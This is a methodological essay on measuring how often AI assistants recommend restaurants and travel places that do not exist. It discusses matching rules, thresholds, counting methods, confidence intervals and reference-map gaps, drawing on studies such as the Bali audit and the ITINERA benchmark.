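| Translated name | Blue Door | Porta Azul | 10 / 10 | Unmatched, wrong | Porta Azul, 20 m | Match, correct |
| Invented branch of a chain | Tortuga Grill Chiado | Tortuga Grill Belém | 70 / 100 | Match, wrong | Adega Sol, 60 m | Match, wrong |
| Blend of Golden Anchor and Silver Lantern | Golden Lantern | Silver Lantern | 71 / 71 | Unmatched, correct | Silver Lantern, 150 m | Match, wrong |
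| Real name, wrong city | Copper Kettle | Copper Kettle, Porto | 100 / 100 | Match, wrong | Adega Sol, 320 m | Unmatched, correct |

The two rules give different results for the translated name, the blend and the restaurant in the wrong city. The name rule rejects the match between "Porta Azul" and "Blue Door" because it doesn't translate the Portuguese, but the location rule accepts it because the restaurant is 20 meters from the address. Because the location rule ignores names, it also accepts the Silver Lantern as a match for the invented Golden Lantern.

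The Copper Kettle passes the name rule, even with the extra test for records from another area, because its name is identical to the record's. A study could prevent such matches by searching only records in the right city, as Chen and colleagues effectively do with their 5 km limit.

Both rules accept the invented branch, but they match it to different restaurants. Removing the district names Chiado and Belém raises the score for the distinctive words to 100, so the name rule matches it to the branch in Belém. The location rule matches it to an unrelated restaurant next door. If a study records only whether each name was matched, the rules will appear to agree here, although both are wrong.

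Three of the five recommendations would send a visitor to a restaurant that isn't there, so the correct share of unmatched names is 60%. The name rule gives 40% and the location rule 20%. Requiring both a similar name and a record within 200 meters would give the right result for every case except the translation, which would raise the share to 80%. The combined rule would also miss any real restaurant whose address the model made up.

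### Choosing the threshold

In the example, a rule that accepted any whole-name score of at least 70 would wrongly match the Golden Lantern, and one that required 95 would reject the misspelled Marigold. No usable threshold would match the Blue Door, a translated name that scores 10. For translated names, a program needs other evidence, such as an embedding, a second language in the search or a list of known variants.

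Raising a threshold can only remove matches, whether false or correct, so the measured fail rate either rises or stays the same. Researchers can label a sample by hand to see how quickly it rises. Suppose a person checks 200 generated names and finds that 120 have a correct record and 80 have none, so the true fail rate is 40%. The figures below are again made up, and for simplicity every false match comes from the 80 names without a record.

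| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches | Missed matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 116 | 20 | 4 | 85.3% | 96.7% | 90.6% | 32.0% |
| 80 | 106 | 12 | 14 | 89.8% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| 90 | 88 | 3 | 32 | 96.7% | 73.3% | 83.4% | 54.5% |

Precision and recall here apply to matches rather than to extracted names. F1 combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1. Here F1 is highest at a threshold of 70, but the fail rate is eight percentage points too low. At 80, F1 is slightly lower, but the fail rate is almost right because false and missed matches nearly cancel out. For a study that reports only an overall fail rate, having similar numbers of false and missed matches matters more than a high F1. A study that reports which restaurants the models recommend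 has more reason to prefer high precision, since each false match attributes a recommendation to the wrong business.

The sample should contain names without a correct record in about the same proportion as the real data. If it contains only real restaurants, a lenient threshold looks harmless because there are no invented ones to match falsely. Dasanaike tested a situation similar to checking for invented places, using voter records with the correct match removed for one query in five. On other data, a fixed threshold of 0.5 had worked well for the new method, with F1 only 1.5 points lower on average than with thresholds chosen from labeled data. On these voter records, two older tools with their own automatic thresholds did better.

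Which names the person examines also matters. *FIRME* (2026), which describes a system for linking names from investor calls to a registry, compared thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 5,610 names that simpler rules had left unresolved. Two people each checked 100 accepted matches per threshold, and the developers chose 0.8 as a compromise between precision and the number of matches. Such a check finds false matches but not missed ones, because nobody looks at the rejected names, and a fail-rate study counts those rejected names. Pitenin reviewed 120 Foursquare records that a strict comparison of names had failed to find in the Bali census, and a third of them were in it.

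The final step is to test the chosen threshold on new examples. Elmahallawy and Eldawy did this for their comparison of requests with descriptions. They decided in advance to lose at most 5% of correct places, and used about 12,000 labeled pairs to choose a cosine threshold of 0.32. On three requests not used to choose it, the threshold lost an average of 6.8% of correct places, slightly more than the limit. It lost none for "an art museum" and almost 10% for "a theme park attraction". GPT-4.1 rather than a person labeled the pairs, so the estimates also depend on that model's judgment.

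### How a repaired matcher changed a result in Bali

Pitenin's study shows that matching errors can also create a false explanation for why assistants recommend some places and not others. Among other questions, Pitenin tested whether assistants are more likely to recommend a venue listed in Foursquare's open database. The result is an odds ratio, the odds of being recommended for listed venues divided by the odds for unlisted ones, with other factors such as the number of reviews held constant. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

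The preliminary odds ratio was 1.70, a statistically significant advantage for venues listed on Foursquare. After validation exposed errors in the matcher, Pitenin repaired it and left the underlying data unchanged. The odds ratio in the final model was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.13), so the apparent advantage had disappeared. Pitenin attributes this to the original matcher making more errors for venues that were not on Foursquare.

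For example, suppose assistants recommend 100 of 400 listed venues and 100 of 400 unlisted ones, so the true odds ratio is 1. If the matcher misses 5 of the recommended listed venues and 35 of the recommended unlisted ones, the odds become 95/305 and 65/335, and the odds ratio rises to 1.6. Collecting more answers would not help, because the matcher would miss the same kinds of names again.

After the repair, Pitenin checked 100 matches by hand, choosing more of those with low scores and weighting the results to represent all matches. About 98–99% were correct, and the errors were concentrated among matches scoring below 95. Refitting the model without those matches did not change the conclusions. This is good evidence that the repaired matcher rarely matches a name to the wrong venue, but the check covered only accepted matches, so it doesn't measure how many the matcher still misses.

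Matching errors can also distort comparisons of fail rates between neighborhoods. If restaurants in one neighborhood more often have names in two languages, a rule based on English spelling will leave more of them unmatched, and the model will seem to invent more places there. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, so a study that compares neighborhoods should check its matches in each one.

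## The fail rate and what it counts

Written as a formula, the fail rate is

FR = 100 · U / N

where N is the number of places the model generated and U is the number left unmatched. The arithmetic is easy, but the counting isn't. A model may name the same café in fifty answers, decline to answer, or suggest a stroll by the lake, and a study has to decide how each of these enters U and N. Two teams could start from the same answers, accept the same matches and still publish very different rates.

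### ITINERA's four cities

Tang and colleagues made early use of the metric in 2024 to test ITINERA, their system for planning one-day city walks. With a travel agency specializing in such walks, they collected 1,233 highly rated itineraries in Shanghai, Beijing, Qingdao and Hangzhou, with details of 7,578 places. Each itinerary comes with a user's request, such as one for an artsy walk that includes the river's bridges and ferries. These totals describe the reference data, and the paper doesn't give the number of places the models generated, which is N in the formula.

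For comparison with ITINERA, the researchers tested Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4.0 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without giving them a list of places to choose from. The prompt asked for at least six specific places. A second GPT-4 prompt also told the model to think step by step and write out its analysis of the request before the itinerary, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers then searched Amap for every place and counted those for which they found no sufficiently similar name. The fail rates were as follows.

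| City | Ernie-Bot 4.0 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 15.2% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Beijing | 12.8% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Qingdao | 21.4% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 17.8% |
| Hangzhou | 24.4% | 19.8% | 23.2% | 18.6% |

The city made more difference than the model. GPT-4's fail rate was almost three times as high in Hangzhou as in Shanghai, and in Hangzhou the older GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. People have probably written more about Shanghai and Beijing, which could explain the difference, but the Hangzhou requests may also have called for more obscure places. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4's rate in every city, though by less than two percentage points everywhere except Hangzhou. A small gain is unsurprising, since analyzing a request gives the model no information about which places exist. These models all date from 2022 or 2023, so the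 rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

An itinerary can have a low fail rate and still be poor. A model that sent every visitor to the Bund, Shanghai's waterfront, would have a fail rate of zero. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the places in the real itinerary each model included, and GPT-4 included only 18.0% in Shanghai. Their measures of route length use coordinates from Amap, which unmatched places don't have, so an eight-stop walk with two unmatched places can only be scored as a six-stop walk.

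The paper gives no fail rate for ITINERA. The system's final prompt includes an instruction to choose only from candidates in ITINERA's own database, and Tang and colleagues state that versions with this database never generated a place from outside it. A rate of zero would follow from this design, so it wouldn't be comparable with GPT-4's 8.2%, which comes from answers generated without a candidate list. It would also show only that the places are in the database, which could include a café that has closed since someone posted about it.

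### Mentions, unique names and averages

Suppose a model answers 100 requests with one restaurant each. Its answers name three real restaurants a total of 90 times and ten invented ones once each. The fail rate is 10% by mention (10 of 100) and 77% by unique name (10 of 13). A user who asks once has a 10% chance of getting an invented restaurant, but 77% of the entries in a directory compiled from all the answers would be invented.

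The two rates differ because real places recur more often than invented ones. If u is the rate by unique name, as a fraction, and the average matched name recurs k times as often as the average unmatched one, then

rate by mention = u / (u + k · (1 − u))

In the example, k is 30. The rates are equal when k is 1, and the rate by mention is higher if the model repeats invented places more often than real ones.

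Chen and colleagues asked each model about each neighborhood 320 times, once for every combination of age, income, sex and residential status in their design. They then divided the number of unmatched unique names by the total number of unique names. Their average of 31.1% is therefore not the chance that a particular recommendation is unmatched. If matched names recurred four times as often as unmatched ones, which is only a guess, about 10% of all recommendations would be unmatched.

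Pitenin's Bali study counts mentions, and 1,511 of its 12,439 mentions (12.1%) remained unmatched. The other 10,928 covered 749 venues, an average of about 15 mentions each, whereas many of the unmatched names appeared only once. If every unmatched name had appeared only once, the fail rate by unique place would be 67%. Some of the difference between 12.1% in Bali and 31.1% in the American cities could therefore come from the counting method rather than from reliability.

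The best argument for counting mentions comes from *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) audited recommendations for doctors, hospitals, nursing homes, financial advisory firms and restaurants, checking restaurants on Google Maps and the rest against official registers. When one model answered without web search, 18.3% of its matched recommendations for advisory firms went to firms with a misconduct disclosure. Counting each firm once gave 9.0%, because the model kept recommending a few large firms with disclosures. They treat the higher figure as the main one because users are more likely to encounter a firm that the model recommends hundreds of times. The same reasoning applies to an invented café that keeps coming up. For restaurants, however, Ibrahim and Zaki report the share of unique names found on Google Maps, so their restaurant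 and doctor figures aren't directly comparable.

The fail rate also depends on how it is averaged across itineraries. If a six-stop itinerary has three unmatched places and a twelve-stop itinerary has none, pooling all the stops gives 3 out of 18, or 16.7%. Calculating a rate for each itinerary and averaging the two gives 25%. The results differ because pooling gives longer itineraries more weight, whereas averaging weights all itineraries equally.

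The fail rate also depends on how the program treats names with several possible matches. Ibrahim and Zaki drop a name that fits more than one entry in the register, which happens with large financial brands and would happen constantly with restaurant chains. If 60 of 100 names have one match, 20 have none and 20 have several, the fail rate is 20% if the last group counts as matched and 25% if the program drops it.

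### The chance that an itinerary contains a failure

A traveler following an itinerary may care most about whether any of its stops is missing. Let p be the fail rate as a fraction, so that each stop has a match with probability 1 − p. If the stops are independent, all n of them have a match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If stops fail independently, GPT-4's 8.2% fail rate in Shanghai means that the chance of at least one failure in ten stops is 1 − 0.918¹⁰, or about 57%. In Hangzhou, where its fail rate is 23.2%, the chance is about 93%. With six stops, the minimum in the prompt, the chances are 40% and 79%.

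Independence is a strong assumption, because some requests are much harder than others. If half the Shanghai requests were for famous sights and produced no failures, the other half would need a fail rate of 16.4% to give the same average. The chance that a ten-stop itinerary contained a failure would then be about 42% instead of 57%. Without assuming independence, we can only conclude from a fail rate of 8.2% that this chance is between 8.2% (if each itinerary fails completely or not at all) and 82% (if no itinerary has more than one failure).

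Published results for trips of different lengths allow a rough test. In *TripTailor*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models plan trips to 40 Chinese cities from supplied travel data. A plan passes their feasibility test if all its information is in the database and nothing essential is missing. The shorter trips lasted 2.7 days on average and the longer ones 4.6. If every day had the same independent chance of passing, the pass rate for longer trips would equal the rate for shorter ones raised to the power of 1.72, the ratio of the unrounded average lengths.

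| Model | Shorter trips | Longer trips, predicted | Longer trips, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 40% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.9% | 74% | 77.1% |
| o1-mini | 83.9% | 74% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 79% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.9% | 91% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92% | 97.7% |

The prediction is within about three points for four of the six models. GPT-4o mini did worse on long trips than the formula predicts, and GPT-4o did slightly better on long trips than on short ones. So the formula gives a reasonable first estimate, but counting the itineraries that contain a failure is better when the data allow it.

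### Clustering and the confidence interval

If failures cluster in certain itineraries, the fail rate is also less certain than it appears. The usual 95% confidence interval treats every place as a separate observation:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

For 82 unmatched places among 1,000, this gives 8.2% ± 1.7 points, or 6.5% to 9.9%.

Now suppose that the 1,000 places come from 100 itineraries of ten stops. Eighty itineraries have no failures, 18 have four and two have five, which again makes 82. Because the failures cluster, most of the information is in which of the 100 itineraries went wrong. The itineraries' fail rates have a standard deviation of 16.5 points. Dividing by √100 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.2 points, so the interval runs from 5.0% to 11.4%, almost twice as wide as before. Only 20% of the itineraries contain a failure, far below the 57% expected if failures were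 independent.

Statisticians describe this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of places per itinerary and ρ is the correlation between places in the same itinerary. In the example, ρ is about 0.29 and the design effect is about 3.6, so the 1,000 places give an estimate about as precise as 275 independent places would. Adding itineraries would narrow the interval much faster than adding places to each one.

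Ibrahim and Zaki show how accounting for clustering can change a conclusion. Without web search, hospital recommendations from the proprietary model in their study matched the register 9.9 percentage points more often in the largest third of metropolitan areas than in the smallest third. The difference was statistically significant when they treated each recommendation as independent. When they instead used a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole metropolitan areas with replacement and recalculates the result, the 95% interval ran from −0.6 to 21.3 points and so included zero. Web search had a much larger effect on doctor recommendations, 53.1 points, and its interval of 47.5 to 58.4 excluded zero.

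None of these intervals accounts for matching errors. Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 30.2% to 32.0% for their average, which is narrow because they have many neighborhoods and models. If their matcher wrongly rejected one real restaurant in ten, the true rate could lie well outside that interval.

### Refusals and vague answers

A model can lower its fail rate by answering fewer difficult questions. For example, suppose two models with the same knowledge of places each receive 50 requests about famous districts and 50 about obscure ones, and give ten names whenever they answer. For both, 5% of the names are unmatched in famous districts and 35% in obscure ones. The first model answers every request and has 200 unmatched names out of 1,000, a fail rate of 20%. The second declines 40 of the requests about obscure districts and has 60 unmatched names out of 600, a fail rate of 10%.

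The lower fail rate isn't evidence of better knowledge, though declining may well be the better behavior. Reporting the number of matched places per request, which is 8.0 for the first model and 5.4 for the second, would show the difference.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on refusals. The open-weight model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested, gpt-oss-120b, never refused when they asked it to list a few well-regarded options. When they asked which doctor or nursing home it would pick for a family member or trust most, it refused 64–84% of the time. When they repeated the analysis with only the three phrasings that the model never refused, the share of doctors who matched the register rose from 4% to 5%, and their conclusions stayed the same. The problem may be smaller for restaurants, since the model never refused a request about them.

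Comparing match rates alone also understates how much web search helped the proprietary model, because match rates leave out refusals. The model named a doctor in 67% of its answers without search and in 93% with it, and search also raised the share of named doctors who matched the register.

A vague answer is a partial refusal that can lower the fail rate. If a ten-stop plan contains two invented restaurants, its fail rate is 20%. If the model instead writes "lunch at a local noodle shop" for both stops, and vague entries are left out of the count, the rate falls to zero, although the plan still doesn't tell the traveler where to eat. A prompt that requires a fixed number of names prevents this, but it encourages the model to guess.

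### Related measures in travel-planning benchmarks

Wang and colleagues report two rates for ItinBench, their Philadelphia benchmark. The out-of-pool rate is the share of plans with at least one place outside the supplied data, and the missing-information rate is the share with at least one vague or absent entry. The two rates have to be read together. In the task that supplied the entire dataset and didn't ask for an efficient route, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an out-of-pool rate of 18%, compared with 52% for Mistral Large. But 52% of Gemini's plans had missing information, and none of Mistral's did. Overall, 52% of Mistral's plans had at least one of the two faults, compared with between 52% and 70% of Gemini's.

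Because the unit is a whole plan, an out-of-pool rate can't be compared directly with ITINERA's fail rate. GPT-4o's rate in the same task was 13%. The benchmark asks for four attractions a day, so a three-day plan has twelve even before restaurants and hotels. Solving the earlier formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − 0.13)^(1/12) ≈ 1.2%

per place, and less if the other stops count too. With only 100 plans in this task, the 95% interval for the 13% runs from about 8% to 21%.

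A place outside the pool may also be real. The Philadelphia dataset has 500 restaurants, 105 hotels and 322 attractions, so a famous restaurant that isn't among the 500 counts as a failure. The measure tests whether a model keeps to the supplied data. When Wang and colleagues supplied only the businesses that fit the user's preferences and asked for an efficient route, 28% of GPT-4o's plans and 30% of those from OpenAI's o1 still contained a place outside the pool. Supplying real places therefore doesn't guarantee a fail rate of zero, and the output of a system like ITINERA should be checked too.

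Shen and colleagues use a similar check called "Within Sandbox", which GPT-4o passed in 96.6% of plans and o1-mini in 78.0%. The check covers all the information in a plan, including trains and flights, so o1-mini's 22% fail rate is not the rate at which it invented places. The most common problem was confusion, such as misapplied transport details or a restaurant listed as an attraction. The database also leaves out hotels and restaurants without a price, category or rating, so some real ones would fail.

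They also report "micro" and "macro" pass rates, which are easy to mistake for rates per place and per plan. Neither measures how many places were unmatched. The micro rate for feasibility is the share of individual checks passed, and each plan has only two checks, "Within Sandbox" and "Complete Information". O1-mini passed these in 78.0% and 97.6% of plans, and its micro rate of 87.8% is the average of the two. The macro rate is the share of plans that pass both checks.

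Newer benchmarks combine even more requirements. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) has an "Authenticity" check for whether information about places is correct, but combines the result with format, feasibility and completeness in one score. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4.1 satisfied 33.5% of these requirements, and 3.1% of its plans satisfied all of them. A fail rate can't be calculated from either number. The paper's delivery rate, the share of tasks for which a model produces a valid itinerary, is more useful for comparisons. On the hardest tasks, it was 97.8% for GPT-4.1 and 11.2% for the small model Qwen3-8B with the same prompting method. A fail rate based only on Qwen's completed itineraries would cover about one task in nine.

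| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Generated place | No match on Amap |
| Chen and colleagues | Unique name in a neighborhood | No match within 5 km of its center |
| Pitenin | Mention | No match in the census of two areas |
| Wang and colleagues | Plan | At least one place outside the supplied data |
| Shen and colleagues | Plan | Any information outside the supplied data |
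| Cheng and colleagues | Requirement or plan | An unmet requirement, whether or not it concerns a place |

### What a reported fail rate must state

Readers can compare fail rates only if each study reports the numerator, the denominator and the unit counted. They also need to know the model's version, the prompt, and whether the model had web search or a list of places. The study should report how many requests the model declined and how it treated vague entries, duplicates and names with several matches. The confidence interval for the fail rate should account for clustering.

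The description of the lookup needs the same detail, including the reference database and its date, the matching rule and its measured errors, and the search area. When Ibrahim and Zaki widened the area from the main city to the whole metropolitan area and matched on name alone, the share of nursing homes that matched without web search rose from 32.7% to 39.2%, even though the model's answers had not changed.

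A report can state all of this in a few sentences. For the clustered example above, with the remaining details made up, it could read: "We sent the model 104 requests for ten-stop itineraries in Lisbon, without web search or a list of places. It declined four and returned 100 itineraries naming 1,000 places, none of them vague. Counting every mention, 82 places (8.2%) had no match within the city limits on Google Places in March 2026, and 20 of the 100 itineraries contained at least one. The 95% interval for the 8.2% fail rate, clustered by itinerary, is 5.0% to 11.4%. In a hand-checked sample of 200 names, the matcher missed six real places and accepted two wrong ones." The prompt, the model's version and the matching rule can go in an appendix.

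## Why an unmatched place may still be real

Even a carefully reported fail rate does not show how many of the unmatched places are invented. The most detailed evidence comes from the Bali audit. Pitenin listed the venues in two small areas, compared the assistants' recommendations with the list, and searched the web for names that had no match.

### How Pitenin listed a whole market

The two areas are greater Canggu and greater Ubud. Both are compact and full of independent restaurants, and many of their visitors speak English and might ask an assistant where to eat. Within fixed boundaries, the census covers the places that Google Places categorizes as restaurants, cafés, bars, coffee shops or bakeries. It contains 4,776 venues, including 70 added by name.

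Because Google returned at most 20 places per query, the program kept dividing crowded areas. Suppose a block has 70 cafés. The first query returns 20, and the only sign of the other 50 is that the response is full. If the block's four quarters contain 25, 18, 15 and 12 cafés, the next searches find every café in the last three quarters, and the program divides only the first again. *Agreement between a web collaborative dataset and an administrative dataset* (Ramírez-Toscano, Skaba and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in Mexico, where Google's limit was 60. Its search circle reached the corners of a rectangle, so halving the rectangle's sides also halved the radius, and the four smaller circles still covered the whole area.

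Without this step, the census would have been least complete in the busiest streets, and many real cafés there would have counted as unmatched. A few venues could still be missing wherever one of the smallest circles was full.

The questions came from eight imaginary customers, such as a backpacker on a tight budget, a couple planning a date and a group looking for food at midnight. Each customer had six wordings for each of two areas, making 96 questions. Over seven days, Perplexity answered each question ten times, ChatGPT and Gemini five times each, and Claude three times, all with web search. This gave 2,208 answers with 12,439 valid mentions of venues. Perplexity supplied 43% of the answers, so the pooled figures are weighted toward it.

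After all corrections, the share of mentions with a match ranged from 84.2% for Claude to 91.4% for Gemini. To save money, Pitenin had limited Claude to two searches per answer, and it used both in 97.6% of its answers. The match rate alone therefore can't show whether Claude scored lower because of this limit, because it named more obscure venues or because it invented more places.

### What became of the unmatched names

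At first, 2,452 of the 12,439 mentions had no match in the census, a fail rate of 19.7%. Pitenin then searched the web for evidence about each name. The approximate counts below come from the published percentages.

| Result of the web search | Mentions | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for a venue in the census | 941 | 7.6% |
| Permanently closed | 93 | 0.7% |
| Real, but outside the two areas | about 59 | 0.5% |
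| Not verified either way | about 1,339 | 10.8% |
| Likely invented | 10 | 0.08% |
| Remainder, probably extraction errors | about 10 | 0.1% |

More than a third of the apparent failures were therefore matching errors. Adding the 142 name variants to the matcher corrected these and left 1,511 unmatched mentions, or 12.1%. That figure still includes the closed venues and those outside the two areas, so some of the unmatched names are already explained.

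The published counts aren't fully consistent. The trade publication PPC Land noticed that a figure in the paper covers the same 2,452 mentions, but its categories add up to 2,860. The figure has 956 unverified mentions, while the text implies about 1,339. Both give 93 closed-venue mentions. The figure also includes 552 mentions of real venues missing from the census, although according to the text these had already been added and shouldn't be in the pool. Removing them leaves 2,308, which still doesn't match 2,452. The figure may come from an earlier stage of the classification.

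Those 93 mentions refer to 14 establishments, so the assistants kept recommending the same closed venues. The true number is probably higher, because a closed café that Google still listed as open would have been in the census, and the check would have counted every recommendation of it as a success. An open venue could also be mistaken for a closed one, because a closure notice may concern a different business. PPC Land reports that Google's AI overview told customers in July 2026 that Anna Mae's Bakery in Millbank, Ontario, was about to close, having confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. Someone who searches the web to check whether a café has closed could make the same mistake.

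### Whether invention is as rare as the audit suggests

Pitenin concludes that assistants with web search almost never invent venues and that outdated information is the practical problem. The first claim goes further than the evidence. The ten mentions, all of one name, met a deliberately strict standard of evidence for invention, but the web search didn't settle the matter for over a hundred times as many. The data alone therefore place the share of invented mentions between 0.08% and 10.8%, where the upper end assumes that all the unsettled mentions were invented. Using the 956 unverified mentions in the figure instead would lower the upper end to 7.8%.

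Invented names should be overrepresented among the mentions that the search couldn't explain, because an invented café usually leaves no trace online, unlike a real one. Of about 1,113 unmatched mentions that the search did explain, ten were likely invented, or 0.9%. Applying this rate to the unverified mentions adds about 12 and gives a total of 0.18%, which may therefore be too low. Pitenin also spent more effort on names with more mentions, so an invention that appeared only once would have received less attention than the one name judged likely to be invented, which came up ten times.

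The assistants probably invented few places, because they could copy names from search results. Many of the unverified mentions may be real venues that are misspelled or little known. Some were probably variants of names in the census, but the evidence was too weak to confirm the match.

The claim that closed venues are the bigger problem is easier to test. Invented mentions would outnumber the 93 closed ones if at least 84 of the 1,339 unverified mentions (6.3%) were inventions, assuming that none of the others were closed. A small field check could settle this. If someone in Bali looked for 50 randomly chosen unverified mentions and found a real venue behind every one, the 95% upper limit on the invented share would be

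1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

which is just low enough to support the claim. Until then, the audit shows that confirmed recommendations of closed venues outnumber confirmed inventions by about nine to one, and that proving a closure is much easier than proving that a place never existed.

Pitenin discloses the commercial interest of Norly, which funded and ran the audit, and describes several safeguards. The hypotheses and analysis plan were public before the main data collection began, the dataset was frozen before the statistical analysis, and later changes are documented. The paper also includes results that are inconvenient for the industry, such as the finding that neither a higher star rating nor a Foursquare listing had a detectable association with whether an assistant recommended a venue at all. These safeguards mainly protect the analysis of which venues get recommended. They offer less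 protection for the classification of unmatched names, which required a separate judgment about each name.

### Real places that the map lacks

The most reliable way to find places missing from a map service is to survey the streets in person. De Menezes, de Matos and colleagues (2020), in *Web Data Mining*, sent trained observers through 285 census tracts in Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte in late 2018. The observers recorded every food shop, restaurant and bar without seeing Google's data. The researchers then matched the 856 outlets the observers found against the 731 in Google Earth by name and location.

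| | Rio de Janeiro | Belo Horizonte | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets on the ground that were in Google's data | 89.7% | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Restaurants and bars on the ground that were in Google's data | 89.5% | 74.1% | 83.4% |
| Outlets in Google's data that were on the ground | 87.1% | 100% | 91.8% |

About one restaurant or bar in six was missing from Google's data or had a record that the program failed to match. A model that correctly named all the restaurants and bars would therefore still have had a fail rate of 17%. The rate would also have depended on the city, at about 11% in Rio and 26% in Belo Horizonte. Google's coverage has probably improved since 2018, so the exact figures may not apply today.

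Coverage can also vary within a city. Ramírez-Toscano and colleagues compared Google's 2021 data with Mexico's official business register in 1,693 census tracts. Google had 18.1 restaurants per square kilometer and the register had 30.6. In the least deprived tracts, Google had more food outlets than the register (60.3 per square kilometer against 52.8), but in the most deprived tracts it had fewer (9.8 against 42.6). Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers classified Google's outlets by keywords in their names. They also compared densities rather than individual businesses. De Menezes and colleagues, who matched individual outlets, found no clear difference between richer and poorer areas in Brazil.

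A gap like the one in Mexico would distort comparisons between neighborhoods, just as uneven matching errors do. Suppose 5% of the names in each of two districts are invented, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of those. If it finds 95% of the real places in one district and 75% in the other, the fail rates will be 9.5% and 28.5%.

Map databases can also lack new places. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, 28 of 200 places from dashboard-camera images and 54 of 241 from a second set of street images had no record in Kuaishou's database of April 2026. The researchers had selected clear examples, so these aren't estimates of how much of a typical street is missing. Chen and colleagues used a 2024 database for their US audit, then repeated the check with 2026 listings. The neighborhoods' fail rates in the two checks had a correlation of 0.986. This is good evidence that the ranking of neighborhoods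 is stable, but it doesn't show that the rates are right, because the correlation would be just as high if every rate had fallen by ten percentage points.

### Estimating how many venues the Bali census missed

Without a street survey, Pitenin estimated the completeness of the Bali census by capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch n₁ fish, mark them and release them. Later they catch n₂ fish and find marks on m of these. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of the catch, m/n₂, is about the same as the marked share of the whole population, n₁/N. The population is therefore about n₁ · n₂/m. Chapman's version, which reduces the bias in small samples, is

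N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In Bali, the census lists 4,776 venues (n₁), Foursquare's open database has 3,516 records of places to eat and drink (n₂), and an estimated 1,789 venues are on both lists (m). The formula gives a total of about 9,400 venues, so the census would contain 51% of them.

The estimate assumes, among other things, that the matching is correct, since every missed match lowers m and raises the total. Pitenin raised m to allow for the missed matches found in the hand review of 120 Foursquare records. The published figures imply that m would otherwise have been around 930 and the estimate about 18,000. Even the corrected estimate is imprecise, because a sample of 120 gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 42% for the share in the census, or a total of roughly 8,400 to 10,700 venues.

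The method also assumes that every record describes a venue that was open at the time. Pitenin kept only Foursquare records refreshed since 2024, but Foursquare says the refresh date changes whenever a web crawl, a user or a human check updates any reference to the place. A crawl could therefore refresh the record of a café that has closed. If 20% of the 3,516 records were out of date and none of these were among the matches, the estimate would fall to about 7,500.

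A third assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a venue more likely to be on the other. This is unrealistic for restaurants, since a popular one is likely to be on both lists and a roadside stall may be on neither. Suppose an area has 500 famous venues and 500 obscure ones, and each list independently includes 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 500 venues, and 410 are on both. The simple formula gives 500 · 500/410, or about 610 venues, when there are 1,000. Pitenin argues that the estimate of 9,400 is probably too high because of missed matches and outdated records, but this dependence between the lists biases it downward.

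The 51% figure also doesn't mean that the census would miss half of the real places an assistant names. Pitenin reviewed the Foursquare records without a match and found mainly small warungs (simple family-run eateries), stalls, and bars or counters inside hotels. Assistants rarely recommend such places. Across the pilot, the main collection and a later repeat, 87.8% of the 16,447 mentions matched a venue in the census.

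Pitenin also reports that the assistants never named the warungs found only on Foursquare. This makes it less likely that the unverified names are real warungs, although this method still could not verify a warung missing from both Google and Foursquare. A further test, in which a program searched Google for names the assistants had supplied, is hard to interpret because the paper counts 119 names but reports 57 new venues and 109 already in the census, a total of 166.

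### Fake and outdated listings

A reference database can also contain places that don't exist, so an invented name may pass the check. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google removed more than 13 million fake business profiles in 2025 and blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits. These figures show how often people try to put false information on the map, but not how much of it remains there.

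*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, a 2017 study by Huang, Grundman and colleagues in collaboration with Google, examined over 100,000 listings that appeared on the map in 2014 and 2015 and were later suspended by Google for abuse. These listings accounted for 0.5% of the times that users saw a listing, and half of them lasted no longer than 8.6 days. Locksmiths made up 25.7% of them and food businesses 7.3%. The researchers could not count fake listings that Google had failed to detect.

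Most of these listings would not have helped an invented restaurant pass a map check, because the restaurants were real. The fraudsters typically took over a restaurant's listing, or created one if it wasn't yet on the map, and linked it to a booking or ordering site that charged a commission. A fake listing would confirm a name that a model made up from memory only if the two names happened to match. The risk is greater for assistants with web search, which could find a fake listing, recommend the place and then pass a check against the same map.

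Outdated listings are probably a larger problem for restaurants. In Rio, de Menezes and colleagues could not find 13% of Google's food outlets on the ground. To map Chicago's bars, *Using Persistent Homology to Analyze Access to Heterogeneous-Quality Resources and Heterogeneous-Severity Nuisances* (2026) started with 949 bars and pubs from OpenStreetMap and kept 734 after checking names and coordinates against Google and updating 19 records by hand. The paper attributes the difference mainly to outdated data in OpenStreetMap, though some of the dropped bars could be absent from Google or have records that the check failed to match.

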